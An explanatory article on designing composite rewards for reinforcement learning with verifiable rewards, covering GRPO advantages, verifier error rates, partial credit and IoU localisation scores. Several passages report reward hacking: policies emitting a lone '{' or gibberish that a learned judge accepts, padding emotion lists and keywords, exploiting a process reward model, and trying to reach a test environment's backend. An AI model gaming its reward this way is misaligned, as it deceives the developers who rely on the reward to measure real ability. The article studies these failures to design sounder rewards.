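# Designing composite rewards for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)

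## What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training a language model in which a computer program scores the model's attempts at a task. The program may compare a final answer with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring outputs less probable. Developers use RLVR for mathematics, programming, science questions and tasks that involve software tools, where they can write a program in advance that defines success.

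The reward often has several parts. A developer may give most of the reward for a correct answer, add some for citing the evidence and for using a format that other software can read, and subtract a little for length. Each addition changes what the model learns, sometimes in ways nobody intended. These effects depend on how training uses the score that the program returns.

### The training loop

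*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an example. One round of training on this question goes like this.

1. The question goes to the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.
2. The policy writes several answers. It picks every token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.
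3. A verifier, the program that checks outputs, finds the number in the box at the end of each rollout, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage: how much better or worse it did than its neighbours.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

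Real training runs do this for many prompts at once, then repeat the process with the slightly changed policy. The reasoning before the boxed answer doesn't affect the score, so a rollout that reaches 77 by luck earns the same 1 as a careful one. The verifier can also misjudge the answer itself.

For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, small checks that run a program on known inputs. If the task is to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, the tests might confirm that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Some developers give a reward only when every test passes, while others make the reward proportional to the number passed. Many different programs would pass all of these tests. Lambert recalls that he and his co-authors first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but chose "verifiable" because a checking function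 can confirm that an output is correct even when there is no single correct answer.

### The objective, and the price of drifting

The name dates from November 2024 and from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The practice is a little older. From 2022 on, a line of work that began with STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", had already trained models on reasoning that ended in correct answers. What Lambert and colleagues added was a plain statement of the goal and a test of it inside a general-purpose training pipeline. The goal is to

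maximise E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy π samples for it, and v(x, y) is the verifier's score, which is set to 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other. E is the average over prompts and outputs. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is estimated by dividing the probability the policy gives one of its own outputs by the probability the frozen copy gives it, taking the logarithm, and averaging over outputs. The result is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β multiplies this logarithm to give the penalty. For example, if training multiplies the probability of each token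 in a 200-token correct solution by about 1.1, the whole solution becomes about 485 million times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of that ratio is 20, so at β = 0.05, the value used to train the final 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty is 1 point and the solution's reward falls from 10 to 9. A wrong output with the same ratio would fall from 0 to −1.

A verifier checks only one thing, so the KL penalty is meant to preserve the model's other existing abilities. Lambert and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they lowered β, the penalty's weight, the policy drifted further and its average score across their whole test suite usually fell, though in one set of runs the model that had drifted furthest had the best average.

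The gains were modest and concentrated on tasks similar to the training data. That data consisted of about 30,000 prompts, including grade-school word problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and instructions with checkable constraints. In trial runs on GSM8K, the team went through its 7,473 questions about 13 times, generating fresh rollouts on each pass. The final 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. Its average across all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model started at 93.5% on GSM8K and stayed there.

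### Programmed checks and learned preferences

The formula above is nearly the same as the older one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two outputs, and developers train a separate neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, usually with the same kind of KL penalty. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function.

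Which of them fits depends on the prompt. Lambert's example for RLHF is a request to explain opportunity cost. A good explanation is clear, accurate and complete, and nobody can write a short program that tests for this. For the sum of the primes below 20, a learned judge would only add computing overhead and guesswork. The overhead is considerable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual RLHF set-up holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and a further network that predicts rewards.

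More importantly, a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that it overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, gives this as the reason for not using neural reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek did use them for general chat, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to the same problem. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's on GSM8K, but the verifier alone did better and the combination made the results noisier. This was one reward model on one dataset, so it does not rule out mixtures in general.

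### From scores to advantages

The algorithm needs to compare each score with a baseline, the score the policy usually gets on that prompt. If the policy always solves a question, another 1 gives it nothing to learn from, but if it fails 15 times in 16, the one success is very informative. Lambert and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the baseline. Earlier in 2024, *DeepSeekMath* had introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each question and uses the group's average score as the baseline. GRPO is now the common choice for RLVR. A value model is typically as large as the policy itself, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs, according to an estimate in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

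GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i from the rewards r of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or a detour. The results for other groups of four are as follows.

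| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 11, 10, 10, 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 10 points to every reward or multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so they are the same whether a correct answer earns 1 point or 10. An answer gets a larger advantage when it is the only correct answer in its group than when it is one of two.

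The last row is a unanimous group, in which every rollout has the same score and there is nothing to compare. The formula gives zero divided by zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the divisor. The same is true of a group of four correct answers. Unanimous groups are a serious problem in the cold start, the early phase in which nearly every rollout scores zero. If a policy solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, this rises to 47%, but generating them takes four times as much compute. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids training on unanimous groups by keeping only those with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

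GRPO as DeepSeek published it has two more parts. The first limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability. The second is the KL penalty, which GRPO moves from the reward to a separate term in the training loss so that it does not disturb the advantages. Developers have weakened this penalty over time. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty altogether to encourage exploration.

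Even the division by the standard deviation is optional. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group mean and stop there, again with no KL term. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 then give advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and the scale of the reward counts again, since rewards ten times as large give advantages ten times as large. (Those runs train only a small set of added weights and leave the original model frozen, which probably holds drift down in any case.)

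### Why the verifier can be any program

Most neural network training differentiates the quantity to improve, so a small change in each parameter must produce a small, measurable change in that quantity. Verifiers return discrete verdicts, such as whether a program passes or fails its tests, which cannot be differentiated this way.

RLVR does not need the slope. Wang and colleagues derive this for the whole family of methods, and without the KL term the argument is short. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the output's probability times its reward. The model's parameters affect the probabilities. They do not appear in the reward, which is just a number attached to a finished text. So only the probabilities need differentiating, and because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

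∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

The reward only multiplies. It sets the direction and the size of the push on an output that the policy has already written.

A toy policy illustrates this and shows why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The policy answers 77 with probability p and 78 with probability 1 − p, and a single parameter controls p through a logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the answer 77 and −p for the answer 78. With rewards of 1 for 77 and 0 for 78, the average update is p(1 − p). Subtracting the average reward, p, changes the rewards to 1 − p and −p. The average update is then p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which also equals p(1 − p). At p = 0.25, the average update is 0.1875 in both cases, but subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of a single sampled update from about 0.105 to 0.047. At p = 0.01, the average update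 is only 0.0099, which is a small example of the cold start problem.

Anything that returns a number can therefore be used as a reward, such as a text search, a compiler, the overlap between two boxes on an image, or a count of tokens. This also makes it easy to keep adding terms to the reward.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the runs of 2026

GRPO and RLVR were first used separately. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, and Lambert and colleagues used a verifier with PPO. DeepSeek combined GRPO with verifiable rewards in January 2025. It trained a large base model with GRPO on rule-based rewards alone, skipping the usual stage of training on worked examples. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school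 students. This gain is much larger than the three points that Lambert and colleagues gained on GSM8K, but the starting model, the test and the amount of training all differed, so the comparison does not show that either algorithm is better.

OpenAI released o1 a few months before R1, and Lambert counts both among the first successful uses of this kind of training. Unlike o1, R1 came with downloadable weights and a published method. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the same article, Huan Sun of Ohio State University suggested that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models.

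NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models show how the company used RLVR in 2026. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described RLVR on many kinds of task together, followed by a separate stage for software engineering, whose rollouts are long and slow, and then RLHF. In June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single RLVR stage that covered terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat, among other tasks. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described running RLVR and RLHF at the same time, sending each sample to whichever verifier or reward model suited its task, with 16 rollouts per prompt and outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. RLVR also works on small models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* used it to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool.

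The word "verifiable" is now used more loosely. The competitive programming reward in the October report is as strict as any in *Tülu 3*. The system compiles the model's C++ code, runs it on the problem's tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. For mathematics and science, however, one of NVIDIA's specialist models trained on another language model's judgments of whether the answers were right. This brings back a learned judge, though one with a much narrower question to decide than which of two essays is better.

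### A reward with several terms

Hardly any of these rewards is pure correctness. Lambert and colleagues took 10 points off any response that hit the length limit before it had finished. DeepSeek paid R1-Zero for accuracy and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, with equal weight, and later added a term for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text easier to read and slightly lowered performance. Each of these is a composite reward, a single number computed from several reward terms. The general form in what follows is

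R = w₁ · correctness + w₂ · localisation + w₃ · format − w₄ · length

where each w is a weight that the designer chooses. Correctness is there because it is the closest a program can get to what the developer wants. Localisation pays for pointing to the right place, such as a region of an image or a line in a file, because a right answer alone may be a lucky guess. Format pays for a layout that the verifier and other software can parse, since a correct answer that no program can find scores as a wrong one. The length term charges for tokens, because long outputs cost time and money and this kind of training tends to make them longer.

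Adding the terms is the simplest way to combine them, but not the only one. NVIDIA rewards its video model for correct answers to questions and for accurate object tracks. Malformed reasoning tags set that reward to zero, and a long but correct response loses at most 5% of it.

Every term also creates another opportunity for reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. Designers sometimes guard against this in the reward itself. In the tool-use run of *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, a rollout scores −0.25 if the model tries to reach the backend of its test environment, whatever else it achieves.

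For example, a policy might have to answer a question about a photograph, draw a box around the relevant object, follow a set layout and stay within a token budget. Its reward could be a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for correctness, 0.5 for localisation, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for length. The localisation score is the overlap between the drawn box and the true one, from 0 to 1, and the length score is the share of the token budget used.

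| Rollout | Correct | Box overlap | Valid format | Budget used | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.55 | +1.21 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.20 | +0.66 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.51 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.10 | −1.36 |

With correctness alone, A and B would each have an advantage of +1, and C and D would each have −1. With the composite reward, A's advantage is almost twice B's, entirely because A has a better box and a shorter text. C and D are both wrong, but C's advantage is much less negative. The size of these effects depends on normalisation within the group as well as on the reward weights. The update uses only the last column, so it raises the probability of every token in rollout A by the same rule, whichever reward term earned the points.

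## Scoring whether the answer is correct

A program assigned the 1s and 0s in that table's correctness column, and such programs make two kinds of mistake. They can give a correct answer a 0, which is a false rejection, or give a wrong answer a 1, which is an accepted error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measures false rejections as a share of all correct answers and accepted errors as a share of all wrong ones. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a low accepted error rate can still mean that many of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are right, and the program rejects 2 of them and accepts 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The false rejection rate is 20% and the accepted error rate is only 10%, but 9 of the 17 rewarded answers are wrong.

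### What each checker compares

The simplest verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key character by character, so it rejects 0.5 if the key has 1/2. It also accepts a wrong answer when the key contains the same mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, cites wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. Extraction can also fail, and the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

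An equivalence checker parses both answers and tests whether they have the same value, so 1/2 and 0.5 match. It can still fail to match answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). Some checkers also allow a tolerance for rounding, which can make them accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested one that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the true value was 10,000 or more, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. Measured quantities need some tolerance, but a designer can compare whole numbers exactly.

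A wrong program can pass its unit tests. The earlier Fibonacci example tests only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that returns the right values for those inputs and 0 for everything else passes all three tests. Tests also fail correct programs, for instance when a task allows a list in any order but the test accepts only one.

Some tasks have no single right string or behaviour, so designers score how closely the output resembles a reference. Token F1 combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "the treaty was signed in 1848", the false output "the treaty was not signed in 1848" scores 0.92, while the correct answer "1848" scores 0.29. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text.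 Misreading an invoice total of 1,250.00 as 7,250.00 changes one character in eight, so the similarity is 0.88. The LaTeX fraction `\frac{1}{2}` has a similarity of only 0.18 to the equivalent plain text "1/2".

*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) describes a document-reading model from Tencent whose reward uses edit distance only for plain text. Tables get separate scores for structure and content. Charts get a score that ignores the order of rows and columns, since it doesn't affect the data.

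### How often checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model and compared the results with GPT-4o's judgments, which agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder problem set. The checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger policies than from weaker ones, because stronger policies solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

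Much of the difficulty in checking answers comes from untidy string handling rather than hard mathematics. Xin took about 5,000 known answers, rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, and tested four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one widely used library in its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, an expression would pass, but the same expression followed by a full stop would fail. These percentages are not error rates for a training run, because real models don't produce the variants equally often. Most of the failures look easy to fix.

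Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated search for loopholes found repairs known to be incorrect that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When language models wrote the tests, however, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference repair.

A language model can also check the answer if it is given the question and the answer key. It can recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes, but it makes errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi collect these rates. The last column is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

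| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Model judges sometimes accept outputs that are not answers. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openers such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. A newer and smaller judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did much better on plainer material. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested it on 473 constructed answers, including off-by-one numbers and odd notation, and it made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer.

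### What the errors do to training

Random mistakes can do surprisingly little harm. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains such results by the difference in the last column of the table. Noise mostly slows learning when this difference is above zero, but more training cannot help when it is zero or negative. The type of error also matters. In code-generation runs with the difference fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

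Real checkers err on particular kinds of output, though, and a policy can learn which. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted specific faults in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain layout, the policy stopped using that layout and caught up with a run that used a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy stopped improving well below the level of the correct-verifier run. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the rollouts in a group all scored the same. The worst fault was accepting any output that contained the word "python", which left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

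False rejections still hurt training. Huang and colleagues tried to recover wrongly rejected answers by running a rule-based checker first and passing only its rejections to a small language model. The policy's average over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. But it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 steps, the policy began to produce answers such as a lone "{" or gibberish, which the model accepted, so the training reward jumped while real accuracy fell. Even the best checkpoint from that run averaged only 55.6. A different kind of trained checker, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed in line with GPT-4o's judgments throughout.

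A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward. Even the three empty answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted could matter in training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with another judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. A designer can avoid rewarding empty answers by having ordinary code mark them wrong, as *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* does.

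More common errors can be harmless if the policy cannot produce them on demand. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on a standard set of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems, which were not used in training, barely differed. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy.

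### Unanimous groups

With a score of 0 or 1, even a perfect verifier often teaches nothing. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, all G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is the sum

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
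| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average success rate underestimates the share of unanimous groups. If half the prompts are impossible for the policy and it solves the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 66% if every prompt had a 5% success rate. False rejections also increase this share. If a checker wrongly rejects half the correct answers to a hard prompt, a success rate of 5% is scored as 2.5%, and the unanimous share rises from 66% to 82%.

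Graded scores break these ties. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of noisy rewards for programming, sets the reward to the share of unit tests passed. Suppose a task has ten tests and eight rollouts pass 6, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0 of them. An all-or-nothing score gives eight zeros and no update. The share of tests passed gives the first rollout an advantage of +2.07, the next two +0.52 each, and the three that pass no tests −1.03 each. The policy can therefore learn from this group before it has solved the task.

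### Getting out of the cold start

If the reward stays at zero, the cause may be a bug. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that failed on small budgets, Verma (2026) recommends first checking the answer extractor and the variation within groups. A parser that never finds the answer produces the same zero reward as a policy that never gets it right. If the parser works, Verma recommends supervised training on worked examples, then partial credit if the reward is still stuck.

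Supervised warm-up raises p before reinforcement learning begins. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 31,327 examples to warm up a model that names the emotions in video clips, then ran reinforcement learning on only 1,000. More warm-up data improved the model before and after reinforcement learning. Choosing easier problems also raises p. Moving from prompts with p = 0.05 to prompts with p = 0.2 cuts the unanimous share from 66% to 17% at eight rollouts. The selection has to be updated as the policy improves, because prompts it always solves are just as useless as prompts it never solves. Li and colleagues sample 16 answers to each candidate prompt before training and discard the prompts the policy already solves consistently.

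Discarding unanimous groups and sampling more keeps the batches full, but it doesn't make hard prompts easier. At p = 0.05 and eight rollouts, the policy must generate about three groups for every one it can use.

Partial credit can also be used only as a fallback. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every rollout in the group has failed. When a process reward model supplied the whole reward, a small policy learned to exploit it, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. The fallback method avoided this.

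### The price of partial credit

A graded score also rewards answers that make no progress toward a solution. Suppose the task is to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, and six of the ten test inputs are not prime. A function that always answers "no" scores 0.6. If the other seven rollouts crash and score 0, GRPO gives this function an advantage of +2.65. A perfect program in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.6 and 1.

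Lian and colleagues ran into a subtler version of the problem. Their model can answer with any emotion words, so the usual metric first reduces different forms of a word to one, then merges synonyms, and then groups related emotions using an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts specific feelings under broader ones. It compares the resulting set with the annotators' set using an F1 score and averages over five wheels. Merging synonyms fairly credits a model that writes "joyful" where the annotator wrote "happy", but it also lets the model add "happy", "cheerful" and "glad" without lowering its score. Each extra word is another chance of a match and lowers the score only if it falls into a new, wrong group. With this metric as the reward, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words.

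The correction multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks once the model lists more words (n) than the annotators did (m). Lian and colleagues tried three versions.

| Factor when n > m | Value for m = 3, n = 6 | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | not given |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |

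All three stopped the long lists. Lian and colleagues prefer the first two, because the reward deteriorated under the strictest one. The repeated runs give no reason to choose between those two, though the logarithmic factor has an awkward edge case. When the annotators gave a single word, log m is zero, so one extra word reduces the score to zero.

The same system without reinforcement learning scored 62.52, and supervised training on the extra 1,000 examples raised that only to 62.84, so most of the gain remains after the correction. The uncorrected model still has the highest score in the table, but its small lead isn't evidence that longer lists are better, because the test uses the same metric, which ignores synonyms. However, scores fell slightly on all four sentiment-analysis tests, partly because the model gave fine-grained emotions when "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

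### Extending the check to open-ended answers

Lambert gave explaining opportunity cost as an example of a request that no short program can grade, but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade such answers by program. The method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), starts from a good reference answer. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out short keywords for each, about 15% of the reference's text in total. During training, a program finds those keywords in the rollout and measures the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides that length by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more, averages the results over the key points, and takes the best match among three references. Small programs that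 check style, such as length and layout, provide a second score with equal weight.

Suppose the keywords for one key point are "scarce", "choice", "next-best alternative" and "forgone", in that order. A rollout that uses each once, in order, scores 1. A rollout that repeats the whole list three times has 12 matches, but only four line up with the reference, so it scores 0.33. If the reward only counted which keywords were present, both would score 1. Jiang and colleagues tried this simple count on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the model padded its answers to match more keywords. It averaged 17.8 over five tests of open-ended writing and instruction-following, compared with 31.1 with the ordered version. The simple count did no better than removing the content score, which gave 18.1.

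A conventional reward model reached 28.8 in the same set-up. Supervised training on the same 10,000 prompts reached 26.7, and with ten times as much data it reached 30.5. The ordered score adds only 0.71% to the time of a training step, compared with 8.28% for the reward model.

The keyword reward still checks only words, so a text that uses the four terms in the right order scores 1 for content even if it gets the concept wrong. A clear explanation that starts from the forgone alternative and uses the terms in reverse order scores 0.25. The results also depend on the model that writes the references and picks the keywords. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama3-70B lowered the average score from 31.1 to 28.9. The keyword reward has no advantage where an ordinary answer check exists. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with the keyword reward led to an average of 51.1 on mathematics tests,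 against 51.9 with the answer check. A single training run can use both rewards. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with the answer check and 5,000 open-ended prompts with the keyword reward scored 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on the open-ended tests.

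## Scoring where the model points

Answer keys, unit tests and keyword matches check the content of an answer. A reward can also check which part of the input the answer refers to. For example, the model might have to draw a box around an object, give the start and end times of an event in a video, quote a span of text, list the faulty lines of a program or name the first wrong step of an argument.

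A verdict alone can be easy to guess, which is one reason to ask for a location as well. In *LogicLens*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested several models on images of documents with altered text. On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 99.9% of the time, but the regions it marked overlapped with the altered text by an average of 0.2%. The published scores imply that nearly every image in that set is forged, so a model that always answered "forged" would almost always be right.

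The same problem arises with reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collects 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions and labels the first false step in each faulty one. A program that flags a solution whenever its final answer is wrong would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound solutions. But it would never identify a wrong step, and it would miss all 24 faulty solutions that reached the right answer.

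Locating the right points can also be the hardest part of the task. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to measure tumours in medical scans by marking the end points of each axis and then calculating the lengths. Giving the model a calculation tool eliminated its arithmetic errors, but the average error in tumour size stayed at about 26% because nearly all of it came from misplaced points.

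### Measuring overlap

The usual score for a region is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = overlap / (predicted area + true area − overlap)

Suppose the true region is a box of 10 by 10 pixels. A box of the same size that is 2 pixels too far to the right shares 80 pixels with the true region. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If the box is 5 pixels off, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. A box of 100 by 100 pixels drawn around the true region contains all of it, but the IoU is only 100/10,000, or 0.01.

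The formula also works for intervals and sets. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 of a video and the model answers 12 to 22, the IoU is again 0.67. If a bug is on lines 12 and 13 and the model lists lines 13, 14 and 15, the IoU is 0.25, because the two lists cover four lines and share one.

Small targets are harder to score well on. A sideways shift of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.96 for a box 100 pixels wide and 0.33 for a box 4 pixels wide. This may partly explain why Yao and colleagues' trained model averaged 88% for the liver but only 20% for the adrenal glands.

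### Pass marks and graded scores

A designer can use the IoU itself as the reward or give a fixed reward when the IoU reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Zeng and colleagues use two thresholds: a mean IoU above 0.8 gets a reward of 0.6, one from 0.5 to 0.8 gets 0.4, and anything lower gets 0.

As with unit tests, a pass mark makes unanimous groups more common. If four rollouts place the 10 by 10 box 4, 5, 6 and 12 pixels off, their IoUs are 0.43, 0.33, 0.25 and 0. All four fail a pass mark of 0.5, but the graded score still ranks them. A pass mark also gives no extra reward for improving a box that already passes. A 14 by 14 box centred on the target has an IoU of 0.51, so a policy can nearly double the area of its boxes without losing reward.

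The argument for a pass mark is that the true boxes are imprecise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, asked 16 people to redraw the boxes that earlier annotators had drawn around defects in AI-generated images. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching boxes divided by the total number of boxes in the two sets. With a match threshold of 0.5 IoU, agreement was only 0.28 for visual flaws such as malformed hands and 0.41 for departures from the prompt. With labels like these, a graded score partly rewards the policy for copying one annotator's choice of edges.

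### When the boxes do not overlap

IoU is zero for a near miss and for a box on the far side of the image. Two variants separate these cases. Distance-IoU (DIoU) subtracts a penalty for the distance d between the centres of the two boxes, relative to the diagonal c of the smallest box that encloses both. Complete-IoU (CIoU) also subtracts a penalty for a difference in shape:

DIoU = IoU − d²/c²

CIoU = DIoU − αv

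Here v grows with the difference between the boxes' width-to-height ratios, and α reduces the shape penalty when the boxes overlap little. The penalty is usually small. For example, a box 20 pixels wide and 5 high, centred on the 10 by 10 target, has an IoU of 0.33 and a CIoU of 0.32.

Yao and colleagues turn CIoU into a reward with the formula exp(−(1 − CIoU)/2), which is 1 for a perfect box. The table shows each score against the 10 by 10 target. All the boxes are square, so CIoU equals DIoU.

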